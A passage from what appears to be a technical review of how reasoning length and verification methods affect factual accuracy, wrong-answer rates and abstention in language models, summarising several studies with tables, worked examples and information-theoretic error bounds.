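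For most models, accuracy levelled off early or never rose. o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort and nothing more at high effort, although their traces more than doubled in length. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points with a trace nearly three times as long.

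The two Gemini models were the main exception. On SimpleQA, both gained more than 6 points when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing more at 2,048. At the smallest budget they often ran out of tokens before they had finished reasoning, so the gains came more from letting them finish than from long deliberation.

Wrong-answer rates changed much more than accuracy. The table gives the changes on SimpleQA in percentage points. The percent signs in the paper evidently mean points, because GPT-5's rise from 20.1% to 41.4% is given there as 21.3%.

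| Model | Increase in reasoning | Change in wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | More than 8-fold | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | About 300 to 3,300 tokens | More than +15 |
| o3-mini | More than 8-fold | +12 |
| GPT-5 | More than 8-fold | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Larger token budget | More than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | About 530 to 1,580 tokens | More than −12 |

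GPT-5 answered 14.9% of the questions incorrectly at low effort, so nine more points would raise that share to about 24%. This is close to the share it got wrong without reasoning, though it now answers about twice as many questions correctly.

The results don't seem to depend on the cautious prompt. When Zhao and colleagues removed its instruction to abstain, wrong-answer rates were much higher (above 90% for Qwen3-8B and above 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), but no model's rate fell consistently with longer reasoning. The pattern was similar on SimpleQA Verified.

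### More answers, not better ones

To find out where the new errors came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question at two reasoning lengths. They looked at questions where one response was wrong and the other was correct or an abstention.

For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors at high effort were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort, and the share was above 85% on the other two question sets. Conversely, 93.1% of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided by reasoning longer became abstentions, and only 6.9% became correct answers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% became abstentions.

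The 95.0% figure is less striking than it looks, because gpt-oss-20b gets few SimpleQA questions right and so has few correct answers to lose. But the totals support the same conclusion. If wrong answers rise by 25 points while accuracy barely changes, abstentions must fall by about the same amount.

Longer reasoning doesn't always make a model more willing to act. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on reports of software bugs that did not exist, where the correct response was to leave the code alone. The model left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Changing the prompt had a larger effect.

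Zhao and colleagues also tried using the extra computation for several traces instead of one long one, sampling up to 15 responses to each question and taking the most common answer. This lowered the wrong-answer rate for all five models tested, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy changed little, except that Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4 points on SimpleQA.

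Most of this improvement also came from abstention. On SimpleQA, 73.9% of the errors that GPT-5 mini avoided became abstentions, as did 96.7% of Qwen3-8B's. This is probably because wrong guesses vary while "I don't know" is always the same. If five responses are 2004, 2005, 2008 and two abstentions, abstention is the most common response and becomes the final answer. Sampling therefore makes guessing less common but recovers few additional facts, whereas a longer trace often makes guessing more common.

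### How a guess becomes a confident answer

One of the SimpleQA questions asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain, and answered "I don't know". At high effort, the trace developed like this:

1. The model suggested 2008, 2004 and 2005, and claimed that the society had named its first fellows in 2001.
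2. It wrote that Mylopoulos received the award "maybe in 2005".
3. It then claimed to recall a sentence naming him as a fellow in that year.
4. It supposed that his CV might list "Fellow of AAAI (2005)", and treated this as support.
5. It admitted that it wasn't entirely sure, then claimed to remember his name from the 2005 list on the society's website.
6. It declared itself "fairly sure" and answered 2005.

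The correct year is 1993. The model had no access to a CV or a website, so each apparent check came from the same memory as the original guess. The trace mentions 2005 more than 20 times, but the repetition adds no independent evidence. The false claim that the fellowships began in 2001 also ruled out the correct answer.

A second example shows a model abandoning a correct lead. The question asked for the central antagonist of a game released ten years before "Tiny Tina's Wonderlands" by the same developer. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrongly assumed that "Wonderlands" came out in 2024 and looked for a game from 2014. Late in the trace, it considered the correct pair, 2022 for "Wonderlands" and 2012 for "Borderlands 2", but rejected it and answered "The Ark" instead of Handsome Jack. At low effort, it had abstained.

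Zhao and colleagues compare this behaviour to confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They also found that on SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's final wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through its traces at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The wrong answer also recurred more often at high effort.

These positions are relative to the length of each trace. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so 17.2% of an average one is longer than an entire average low-effort trace. The wrong answer therefore probably appeared later in absolute terms, with much more text after it. We would also expect more repetition in a longer trace. Zhao and colleagues made these measurements only for wrong answers, so it's unclear whether correct answers appear and recur in the same way. To show that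 an early guess biases what follows, they would have to insert different guesses into the same trace and compare the results.

### What longer reasoning cannot add

Zhao and colleagues derive the information limit mentioned earlier as a theorem. They treat the answer, A, as a random draw from m candidates. Training produces a fixed model, M, which may or may not contain information about A. The model then writes a transcript, T, which can be one long trace or many samples, and a response, R, is derived from it. The truth can affect the response only through this chain:

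A → M → T → R

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Processing can lose information about A but cannot create it, so for any given question

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

The response therefore contains no more information about the truth than the model did before it started reasoning. A result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate. With information measured in bits,

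P(R ≠ A) ≥ 1 − [I(A; M) + 1] / log₂ m

Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely answers and the model has no information about which is correct. Since log₂ 1,000 is about 9.97, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/9.97, or about 90%. This bound is loose, because guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. If the model had 5 bits of information, about half of what it needs to identify the answer, the bound would fall to about 40%.

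Most of the slack in the bound comes from a simplification in the proof. The "+ 1" allows a full bit for uncertainty about whether the response is correct, as much as for a fair coin toss. But when the response is almost always wrong, there is almost no uncertainty. Using the exact amount instead raises the bound in the first example to about 99.7%.

The inequality counts abstentions as errors. Zhao and colleagues therefore derive a second version for wrong answers alone:

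wrong-answer rate ≥ attempt rate − [I(A; M) + 1] / log₂ m

In the example with no information, a model that attempts 30% of the questions must get at least 20% of all the questions wrong, and one that attempts 80% must get at least 70% wrong. If longer reasoning leads to more attempts without bringing out more information, errors must increase. The evidence that longer reasoning leads to more attempts comes from experiments, not from the proof.

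These results rest on several assumptions:

- The model's parameters stay fixed and it consults no outside source.
- Every candidate answer is equally likely. This matters only for the error bounds. If one answer is much more common than the others, a model can often be right by guessing it.
- In the case the researchers call "arbitrary facts", the answers to different questions are also independent. A model that never saw a particular fact in training then has no information about it. Real facts are often related, as with the kings of Nepal.

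The theorem is consistent with the finding that reasoning improves recall, because it limits the response only to what the model contains. If a model has stored a fact but cannot retrieve it directly, I(A; M) is high while I(A; R) is low, and reasoning can narrow the gap. Filler text also narrows it, up to a point.

Researchers cannot measure I(A; M) for a real model and question, so they can't use the theorem to predict where accuracy will level off. The theorem is consistent with a plateau, or with a steep rise if the model has stored the facts. It is also consistent with a decline, because a long trace can lose information that a short one would have used.

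### When the model can reach the evidence

Longer reasoning can help with compute-limited errors but not with information-limited ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a compute-limited error when asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, the model worked out only her new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

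This was typical of the model's results on FRAMES. Of the errors it avoided by going from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% became correct answers, compared with the 6.9% for Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA. This fits the distinction, because many FRAMES questions require steps a model can complete if it knows the facts, while most SimpleQA questions require only the fact itself.

A search tool can turn an information-limited question into one the model can answer. With an outside source O, the limit in the theorem becomes I(A; (M, O)), which can be much higher than the limit for the model alone. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect with GPT-5 mini on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

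| Condition | Accuracy, less → more reasoning | Wrong-answer rate, less → more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| With search | 41.2% → 53.0% | 16.6% → 8.0% |
| Without search | No change | Up by more than 10 points |

Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens but was no more accurate. With search, it gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Its abstention rate fell only slightly, from 42.2% to 39.0%, while the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 71% to 87%, so greater willingness to answer cannot explain the improvement.

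Zhao and colleagues present the search condition as compute-limited, but it probably mixes both kinds of error. The evidence was in the document collection, but the model still had to find it. Like gpt-oss-20b on the same benchmark, GPT-5 mini may have searched more at higher effort, so it could have improved by finding more documents, using them better, or both. When the evidence is already in the prompt, more effort doesn't reliably help. gpt-oss-20b did best at medium effort on the Wikipedia texts that Tighidet and colleagues supplied, and o3 did best at medium effort on SEAL-0.

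### Effort settings on newer models

Artificial Analysis ran *AA-Omniscience*, its closed-book test of 6,000 questions, on several models at more than one effort setting. The table covers models from 2025 and early 2026. The wrong-answer rates are calculated from the firm's figures for accuracy and guess rate, and the net score is accuracy minus the wrong-answer rate.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Guess rate | Net score |
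|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 28% | 62% | 86% | −34 |
| GPT-5 | Low | 37% | 47% | 76% | −10 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 39% | 49% | 80% | −10 |
| GPT-5 | High | 41% | 49% | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | 18% | 72% | 88% | −54 |
| GPT-5 mini | Medium | 22% | 33% | 42% | −11 |
| GPT-5 mini | High | 24% | 41% | 54% | −17 |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 29% | 43% | 61% | −14 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 38% | 38% | 61% | 0 |
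| GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 44% | 45% | 80% | −1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low | 16% | 66% | 78% | −50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | High | 22% | 72% | 91% | −50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Low | 47% | 45% | 85% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |

The first step up from minimal or no reasoning raised accuracy and lowered the wrong-answer rate for all three models tested at those starting levels. With further increases, the GPT models gained some accuracy but usually also made more errors, so their net scores stayed about the same or got worse. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both measures from low to high effort, and its guess rate rose only because the denominator shrank.

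The best setting for the GPT models therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a correct one. Going from medium to extra-high effort raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 6.1 points and its rate of wrong answers by 7.1 points. That is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 0.86 times the benefit of a correct one. For GPT-5 mini, going from medium to high effort is worthwhile only if the harm is less than about 0.21 times the benefit.

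Among the leading models of late 2026, the highest reasoning settings also give nearly equal results. On *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high effort, while Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 66% at extra-high effort and 67% at maximum. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' revised set of questions, Claude Fable 5.1 again gained one point between these two settings, from 67% to 68%. These comparisons don't show how much the models gain between low and high effort.

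Changing the model can affect guessing far more than changing the reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol had a guess rate of 92% at maximum effort, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which was also 4 points more accurate. Gemini 4 Carbon had a guess rate of 11% at high effort, compared with 91% for Gemini 3 Pro, although the two models answered different versions of the test. A model can therefore reason at length without guessing often.

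The value of effort also varies by model and by the cause of the errors in other kinds of task. *CaveBench* (2026) asks six-step questions about physical systems shown in images. When effort was raised from low to high, the share of questions with every step correct rose from 59.5% to 74.0% for OpenAI's Sol model but fell from 15.5% to 8.0% for Google's Gemini. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), an 85-item test of careful looking, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with no reasoning and only 10.6% at extra-high effort, which cost nearly a hundred times as much. The paper attributes the low scores to a failure to extract the right evidence from the images, which further reasoning did little to correct.

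## Checking draft and intermediate answers

Checking works best when it brings in evidence that the draft did not use. In tests from 2023, language models that only reread their own answers usually became less accurate. More recent systems get better results by splitting the question or the reasoning trace into separate claims and looking for evidence on each. Letting the verifier reason before its verdict raises its average accuracy, but when very few false alarms are acceptable, it can catch fewer errors than a verifier that doesn't reason first.

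A check can take three forms. A model can reread its own answer without new information, which can fix only errors caused by too little computation. A different model can judge the answer, which can add information the first model lacks. Or either model can search for documents that confirm or contradict the answer.

### When a check helps

Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, s the share of correct drafts that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. If the system gives only the accepted answers, their accuracy is

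ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

Suppose 70% of drafts are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct drafts and 30% of the wrong ones. For every 100 questions, it accepts 63 correct drafts and 9 wrong ones, so 87.5% of the answers given are correct. But it also rejects 7 correct drafts. Filtering makes the answers users see more accurate whenever the verifier accepts a larger share of correct drafts than of wrong ones, but it can't increase the number of correct answers.

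Increasing that number requires revision. If revision spoils a share b of the rejected correct drafts and repairs a share r of the rejected wrong ones, overall accuracy becomes

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)r − p(1 − s)b

Suppose 70% of drafts are correct, and a verifier rejects 10% of the correct drafts and accepts 30% of the wrong ones. If revision spoils half of the rejected correct drafts and repairs 30% of the rejected wrong ones, accuracy gains 6.3 percentage points and loses 3.5, rising to 72.8%. A verifier that shares the drafter's mistakes might accept 80% of the wrong drafts. Revision would then gain only 1.8 points and still lose 3.5, so accuracy would fall to 68.3%. With the other values unchanged, checking lowers accuracy once the verifier accepts more than about 61% of wrong drafts.

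Checking also helps less when the drafts are better, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. With f back at 0.3, the same verifier lowers accuracy once more than about 81% of the drafts are correct. A check that improves one model's accuracy may therefore reduce the accuracy of a successor that writes better drafts.

### A model rereading its own answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. They also ran a version that used the reference answer to decide when to stop, so the models never revised a correct answer. Two earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction under that condition. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA)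 and 100 HotpotQA questions asked without documents.

| Model | Question set | First answer | After two reviews | With the reference answer as a stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
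| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Without the stop signal, accuracy fell in all six cases. GPT-3.5's accuracy probably fell so sharply on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options are plausible, so asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards another option.

In the last column, where s = 1 and f = 0, GPT-4 corrected 10 of the 51 HotpotQA answers it had got wrong, although some corrections may be luck, since each review gave it another attempt. It sometimes produced a better answer but could not tell which answers needed correcting.

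Having copies of a model criticise each other was no better than taking a majority vote. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy after two rounds of debate, which took nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

In Chain-of-Verification, a prompting method also from 2023, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers them without seeing the draft, and then writes a final answer. If the draft answer is "Malfunkshun", the model might ask which band Andrew Wood sang in before Mother Love Bone. Hiding the draft removes the pressure to agree with it, but if the model has learned the wrong band for Wood, it will probably name that band both times.

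Unlike GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reasoning models are trained to reason at length, and they often review their work as they write. In mathematics, these reviews can improve answers without outside evidence. Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, monitored how confident Qwen3-8B was in its most recent tokens. When confidence fell below a threshold, they had the model look for a mistake in its unfinished trace and continue from the correction. On AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems, this method solved 25 (83.3%) with a budget of 32 traces per problem. Rewriting from the last sentence without looking for a mistake solved 23 (76.7%), and dropping the low-confidence traces solved 22 (73.3%).

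This benefit seems less likely with facts, because a model can redo a calculation and notice that the results differ, but it can check a date only by recalling it again, as gpt-oss-20b did with the date of John Mylopoulos's fellowship.

### Checking an answer one requirement at a time

Difficult search questions usually set several conditions, and a wrong answer may meet most of them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, therefore had a model check each condition separately:

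1. The model turns the question into a list of requirements that a correct answer must meet.
2. It searches and proposes an answer.
3. For each requirement, it searches again and records whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The system scores the answer by the share of requirements with support.
5. If the score is 1, the system stops. Otherwise it makes another attempt, up to a fixed number, and returns the answer with the highest score.

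The same reasoning model proposes and checks the answers, so this tests self-checking with new evidence. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash on 564 questions from four search benchmarks, with both models at medium effort for searching and checking. The table gives average accuracy. Every method except the first chose from the same four attempts.

| How the system chooses its answer | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
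|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| Most common answer | 60.1% | 73.1% |
| Highest stated confidence | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| Highest overall verification score | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| Model reviews all four answers and writes its own | 66.3% | 76.8% |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | 76.9% |

Much of the gain comes from making four attempts and choosing among them in any reasonable way. FineVerify got six more questions right with GPT-5 mini, and one more with Gemini 3 Flash, than asking the model to review all four answers. Its advantage appears larger with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 mini's accuracy with FineVerify rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16, while accuracy with majority voting hardly improved and accuracy with the other methods levelled off or rose slowly.

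Choosing among the answers was rarely the main difficulty. When at least one of GPT-5 mini's four answers to a BrowseComp-Plus question was correct, FineVerify chose a correct one 99.2% of the time, compared with 97.6% when the choice was based on the model's own stated confidence. These figures imply that 78 of FineVerify's 79 errors on BrowseComp-Plus were on questions where all four answers were wrong. Verification was harder on the other three benchmarks, which use the live web. Across all four benchmarks, about a fifth of the errors (39 of 184) came from choosing a wrong answer over a correct one.

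Checking answers works better when missing evidence counts against them. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues gave full credit for requirements that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely above a single attempt. Half credit made almost no difference, at 61.0%. Full credit fails because searches seldom contradict a wrong answer directly. In a sample of five wrong answers from GPT-5 mini, the model found support for 26 of the 60 requirements, a contradiction for 3 and neither for 31. For five correct answers, it found support for 55 of 58. Human reviewers agreed with 114 of these 118 judgements.

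Even a correct answer often fails at least one requirement. BrowseComp-Plus questions have about 13 requirements each. If a correct answer has an independent 95% chance of support on each one, it passes all 13 only about half the time. FineVerify can still select a correct answer that falls short because it compares scores instead of rejecting every answer that scores below 1.

The checks also exposed errors in 10 of 200 benchmark questions, including one that treated two people with the same name as one person. The researchers corrected these errors before calculating their main results, and the corrections might have favoured their method. But accuracy still rose from 53.3% to 64.0% on 150 other questions that they left unchanged. The overall verification score reached 63.3% on the same 150 questions, one fewer correct answer.

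*Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter rule to questions with many answers, such as who worked at both the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School. In its system, RI²VER, a Llama 3.1 model reads 200 passages one at a time and lists every possible answer. The 8-billion-parameter version then writes verification questions. One is about the category (is this a person?), and the others are about single facts (did this person work at Curtis?). The system retrieves one extra passage for each factual question, and the 8B model answers true or false without a reasoning trace. The system keeps a candidate only if every verdict is "true".

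The table shows how these checks changed the precision, recall and F1 of the lists on two question sets.

| Model that wrote the list | Question set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | QAMPARI | 10.2 → 31.4 | 69.5 → 60.2 | 16.3 → 36.3 |
| 70B | QAMPARI | 27.8 → 37.2 | 66.5 → 58.9 | 35.4 → 40.7 |
| 8B | RoMQA | 6.5 → 15.4 | 44.2 → 32.1 | 8.4 → 15.8 |
| 70B | RoMQA | 12.9 → 19.6 | 40.2 → 31.5 | 14.4 → 19.2 |

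The same verifier improved the 8B model's lists much more than the 70B model's. Applying the acceptance formula to the QAMPARI figures, with precision as p, suggests that the verifier kept nearly 90% of the correct answers from either model. It also accepted about 22% of the 8B model's wrong answers, but about 58% of the 70B model's. These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over questions, but they suggest that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch.

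The researchers examined 100 QAMPARI answers that had passed the checks but were marked wrong, and found that only 38 were actually wrong. The others were missing from the reference list, repeated a listed answer under another name, or were more or less specific than the reference.

The ablation shows where the verification questions matter. The first row gives the full system's F1 with the 8B model, and the other rows give the change from that score.

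| Version | QAMPARI, simple | QAMPARI, two conditions | QAMPARI, chained facts | RoMQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 25.13 | 53.92 | 41.96 | 15.83 |
| No extra passage | −1.64 | −3.09 | −3.10 | −1.20 |
| No category question | −1.16 | −0.74 | −4.30 | −0.63 |
| No factual questions | −8.73 | −24.12 | −18.48 | −5.75 |
| One verdict on the original question | −1.21 | −8.43 | −6.45 | −2.60 |

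On simple questions, one verdict on the whole question is nearly as good as several separate verdicts, but separate verdicts become much more useful when an answer has to meet two conditions.

Of 100 sampled correct answers that RI²VER removed on QAMPARI, 83 lacked adequate evidence, while the verifier misjudged adequate evidence for 12. Better searches would therefore save more of these answers than better reasoning would. Simply adding passages did not work, however, as F1 declined slightly with more than one extra passage per question.

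### Correcting a trace before it ends

FineVerify and RI²VER check finished answers, but a false claim early in a trace can mislead every later step. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckRLM*, check the trace while the reasoning model is still writing it:

1. After each paragraph, a checking model lists the factual claims that bear on the question.
2. The system searches for the original question and for each claim, and takes three documents per search.
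3. The checking model corrects any false claims and changes as little else as possible. If the claims are correct or the documents are irrelevant, it leaves the paragraph alone.
4. The reasoning model continues from the corrected text. The cycle can run up to ten times.

One question is when the director of the film "Slap Her... She's French" was born. Without checking, the reasoning model wrongly names Jim Abrahams as the director and gives a birth date for him. If the system checks only the finished trace, it replaces Abrahams with the real director, Melanie Mayron, but the trace contains no birth date for her, and the model answers "1965". If the system checks the trace while the model is reasoning, it corrects the director first. The model then gives a wrong birth date for Mayron, which the next check corrects to October 20, 1952.

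The table gives word-overlap F1 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The SimpleQA results come from 500 questions with a document collection to search.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 38.4 | 34.6 | 18.5 | 10.5 |
| Plain RAG | 52.7 | 46.4 | 19.3 | 31.4 |
| Search-o1 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B checks the finished trace | 58.8 | 60.2 | 31.5 | 38.3 |
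| Llama-3.3-70B checks during reasoning | 66.3 | 73.4 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B checks the finished trace | 46.7 | 47.6 | 24.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B checks during reasoning | 61.6 | 65.5 | 33.3 | 36.0 |

Checking during reasoning worked better than checking afterwards on every dataset, with either checking model. One likely reason is that it corrects mistakes earlier. GPT-4o traced 458 corrections on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 340 of them came in the first two checks. But repeated checks also involve repeated searches that include the original question, so the model receives more documents whether or not it has made a mistake. The results are consistent with the earlier finding that false facts in a trace are associated with wrong answers, but they do not prove that the corrections alone caused the improvement.

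The size of the checking model also matters. Llama-3.3-70B is more than twice as large as the reasoning model it corrects. When the smaller Qwen2.5-14B did the checking, the system was no better than Search-o1 on HotpotQA or MuSiQue and 6 points worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. After preference training, the 14B checker brought the system roughly level with Search-o1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA (71.2) and slightly ahead on HotpotQA (63.2).

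With the 70B checker, Qwen3-8B scored 61.9 on HotpotQA and 69.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, up from 29.3 and 31.1 without documents. Qwen3-8B is a quarter the size of QwQ-32B but came within 5 points of it, which suggests that the searches and the checking model account for much of the accuracy. Having the 70B model answer alone from the same documents would show how much the reasoning model adds.

### Checking steps when the evidence is already there

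An intermediate check can also help without a new search, provided that the model already has the evidence. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectFact*, tested this on a related task, in which GPT-4o-mini receives a claim and all the relevant evidence and judges whether the claim is true. The system identifies people or things that the claim only describes, breaks the claim into smaller questions, answers them and combines the results. It makes two kinds of check along the way:

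- **Evidence drift:** The model answers each smaller question again without the evidence. If both answers agree, the first may have come from memory, so the model must answer once more and quote the sentence that supports it.
- **Reasoning reflection:** The model looks at the input and output of a reasoning step and judges whether one follows from the other. If not, it repeats the step.

The reflection check targets errors such as one in which an agent replaced a claim's description of "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with the title "War Dogs". The agent identified the film correctly but removed the incorrect year, which could have shown that the claim was false.

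The table shows results on two sets of claims, grouped by the number of facts the model has to combine. Each result is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

| Version | HOVER, 2 facts | HOVER, 3 | HOVER, 4 | EX-FEVER, 2 | EX-FEVER, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 83.33 | 76.91 | 73.74 | 86.68 | 80.55 |
| No evidence-drift check | 82.69 | 76.02 | 72.57 | 84.21 | 77.84 |
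| No reasoning reflection | 80.68 | 73.77 | 69.98 | 84.04 | 76.68 |

The reflection check added 2.6 to 3.9 points, and the evidence-drift check added 0.6 to 2.7. Both helped more on longer chains. On the two-fact claims in EX-FEVER, they helped by almost the same amount.

Reasoning reflection is also a form of rereading, but it improved results, while the reviews in Huang and colleagues' tests made them worse. One probable reason is that its task is narrower, since the model only has to judge whether one piece of text follows from another and is given both. However, the comparison doesn't include a majority vote with the same number of model calls, so part of the gain could come from extra computation. Invented facts remained the main weakness, accounting for 82.5% of the errors in a sample of 40 cases.

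### Choosing how strict the check should be

FineVerify mostly compares answers with each other, but a system with a single draft needs a cutoff for rejecting it. Chegini and colleagues tested how reasoning affects this decision in hallucination detection. The verifier reads a question, a context and an answer, and estimates the probability that the context does not support the answer. The test therefore measures whether answers are faithful to the context, not whether they are true. The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful answers that the verifier flags (1 − s), and recall is the share of unfaithful answers that it flags (1 − f).

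At the usual cutoff of 0.5, reasoning raised accuracy from 81.4% to 85.8% for QwQ-32B and from 71.9% to 83.0% for Lynx-8B, a model trained for this task. But with reasoning, QwQ-32B flagged 10.3% of the faithful answers. A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, and recall fell more with reasoning. The table shows recall without and with reasoning at four limits on the false-alarm rate.

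| Model | Accuracy at 0.5 | Recall, 1% limit | 3% limit | 5% limit | 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% | 61.6% → 62.0% | 65.6% → 69.1% | 77.4% → 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.4% → 85.0% | 51.3% → 35.0% | 61.7% → 55.5% | 65.9% → 66.0% | 77.9% → 84.2% |
| K2-Think | 83.1% → 85.7% | 54.4% → 53.3% | 64.6% → 63.4% | 69.6% → 68.2% | 81.5% → 86.8% |
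| Lynx-8B | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% | 53.8% → 53.0% | 59.0% → 60.5% | 71.6% → 77.9% |

The cause resembles the one in passage reranking, where a reasoning trace pushed relevance scores to the extremes. Chegini and colleagues stopped traces after each token and measured the probability the model gave its verdict. In a related safety test, the probability it gave to a harmless message being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the trace continued. On average, this probability rose steadily through the traces that ended in false alarms. These mistaken verdicts end with about the same score as correct ones, so a stricter cutoff cannot separate them.

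The effect of reasoning varied widely across the six datasets behind these averages. About two-thirds of the examples come from one of them, HaluEval, where reasoning lowered QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit from 66.2% to 45.9%. On questions about COVID-19 research, reasoning raised recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. If each dataset counts equally, QwQ-32B's average recall at this limit is 29.7% without reasoning and 28.8% with it, so the disadvantage of reasoning nearly disappears. Reasoning was especially useful on financial documents, where it raised accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5%. Operators therefore have to test the model with and without reasoning on documents like their own.

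The best cutoff also depends on how accurate the drafts are. The next table applies the revision formula to QwQ-32B's average rates and shows the change in correct answers per 1,000 questions. The calculation counts faithful answers as correct and again assumes that revision spoils half of the rejected correct drafts and repairs 30% of the rejected wrong ones.

| False-alarm limit | 70% of drafts correct: direct verdict | With reasoning | 90% of drafts correct: direct verdict | With reasoning |
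|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +43 | +32 | +11 | +7 |
| 3% | +45 | +45 | +5 | +5 |
| 5% | +42 | +45 | −3 | −2 |
| 15% | +17 | +24 | −44 | −42 |

When 70% of drafts are correct, a false-alarm limit of 3% to 5% works best, and reasoning makes little difference in that range. When 90% are correct, only a strict limit clearly helps, and at that limit a direct verdict works better than reasoning. Reasoning helps the verifier most clearly at looser limits, which suit systems where a false alarm does little harm, for example because a person reviews every flagged answer.

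Operators can also average a model's scores with and without reasoning. For QwQ-32B, the average generally matched or beat the better mode on each dataset, and on the COVID-19 questions it caught 79.2% of the unfaithful answers at the 1% limit. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked less well. In the safety tests, where the researchers compared the two kinds of score, QwQ-32B's stated confidence caught none of the unsafe texts at the 1% limit on several datasets. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so there is no suitable place to set a strict cutoff.

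Setting such a cutoff also takes many labelled examples. With 500 faithful answers for calibration, the five highest-scoring ones determine where a 1% limit falls, so a few mislabelled or unusual cases can move the cutoff considerably.

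## Deciding whether to answer

At the end of the pipeline, the system answers, searches again or abstains. The best choice depends on how likely the draft is to be correct and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Reasoning models usually state their confidence more accurately than other models, which should help. But by default, they are also more likely than other models to answer questions that they should decline.

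### The confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the draft has a probability p of being correct, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p)c

Answering therefore beats abstaining only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the system should answer only if its confidence is above 50%. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%, and with c = 9 it is 90%.

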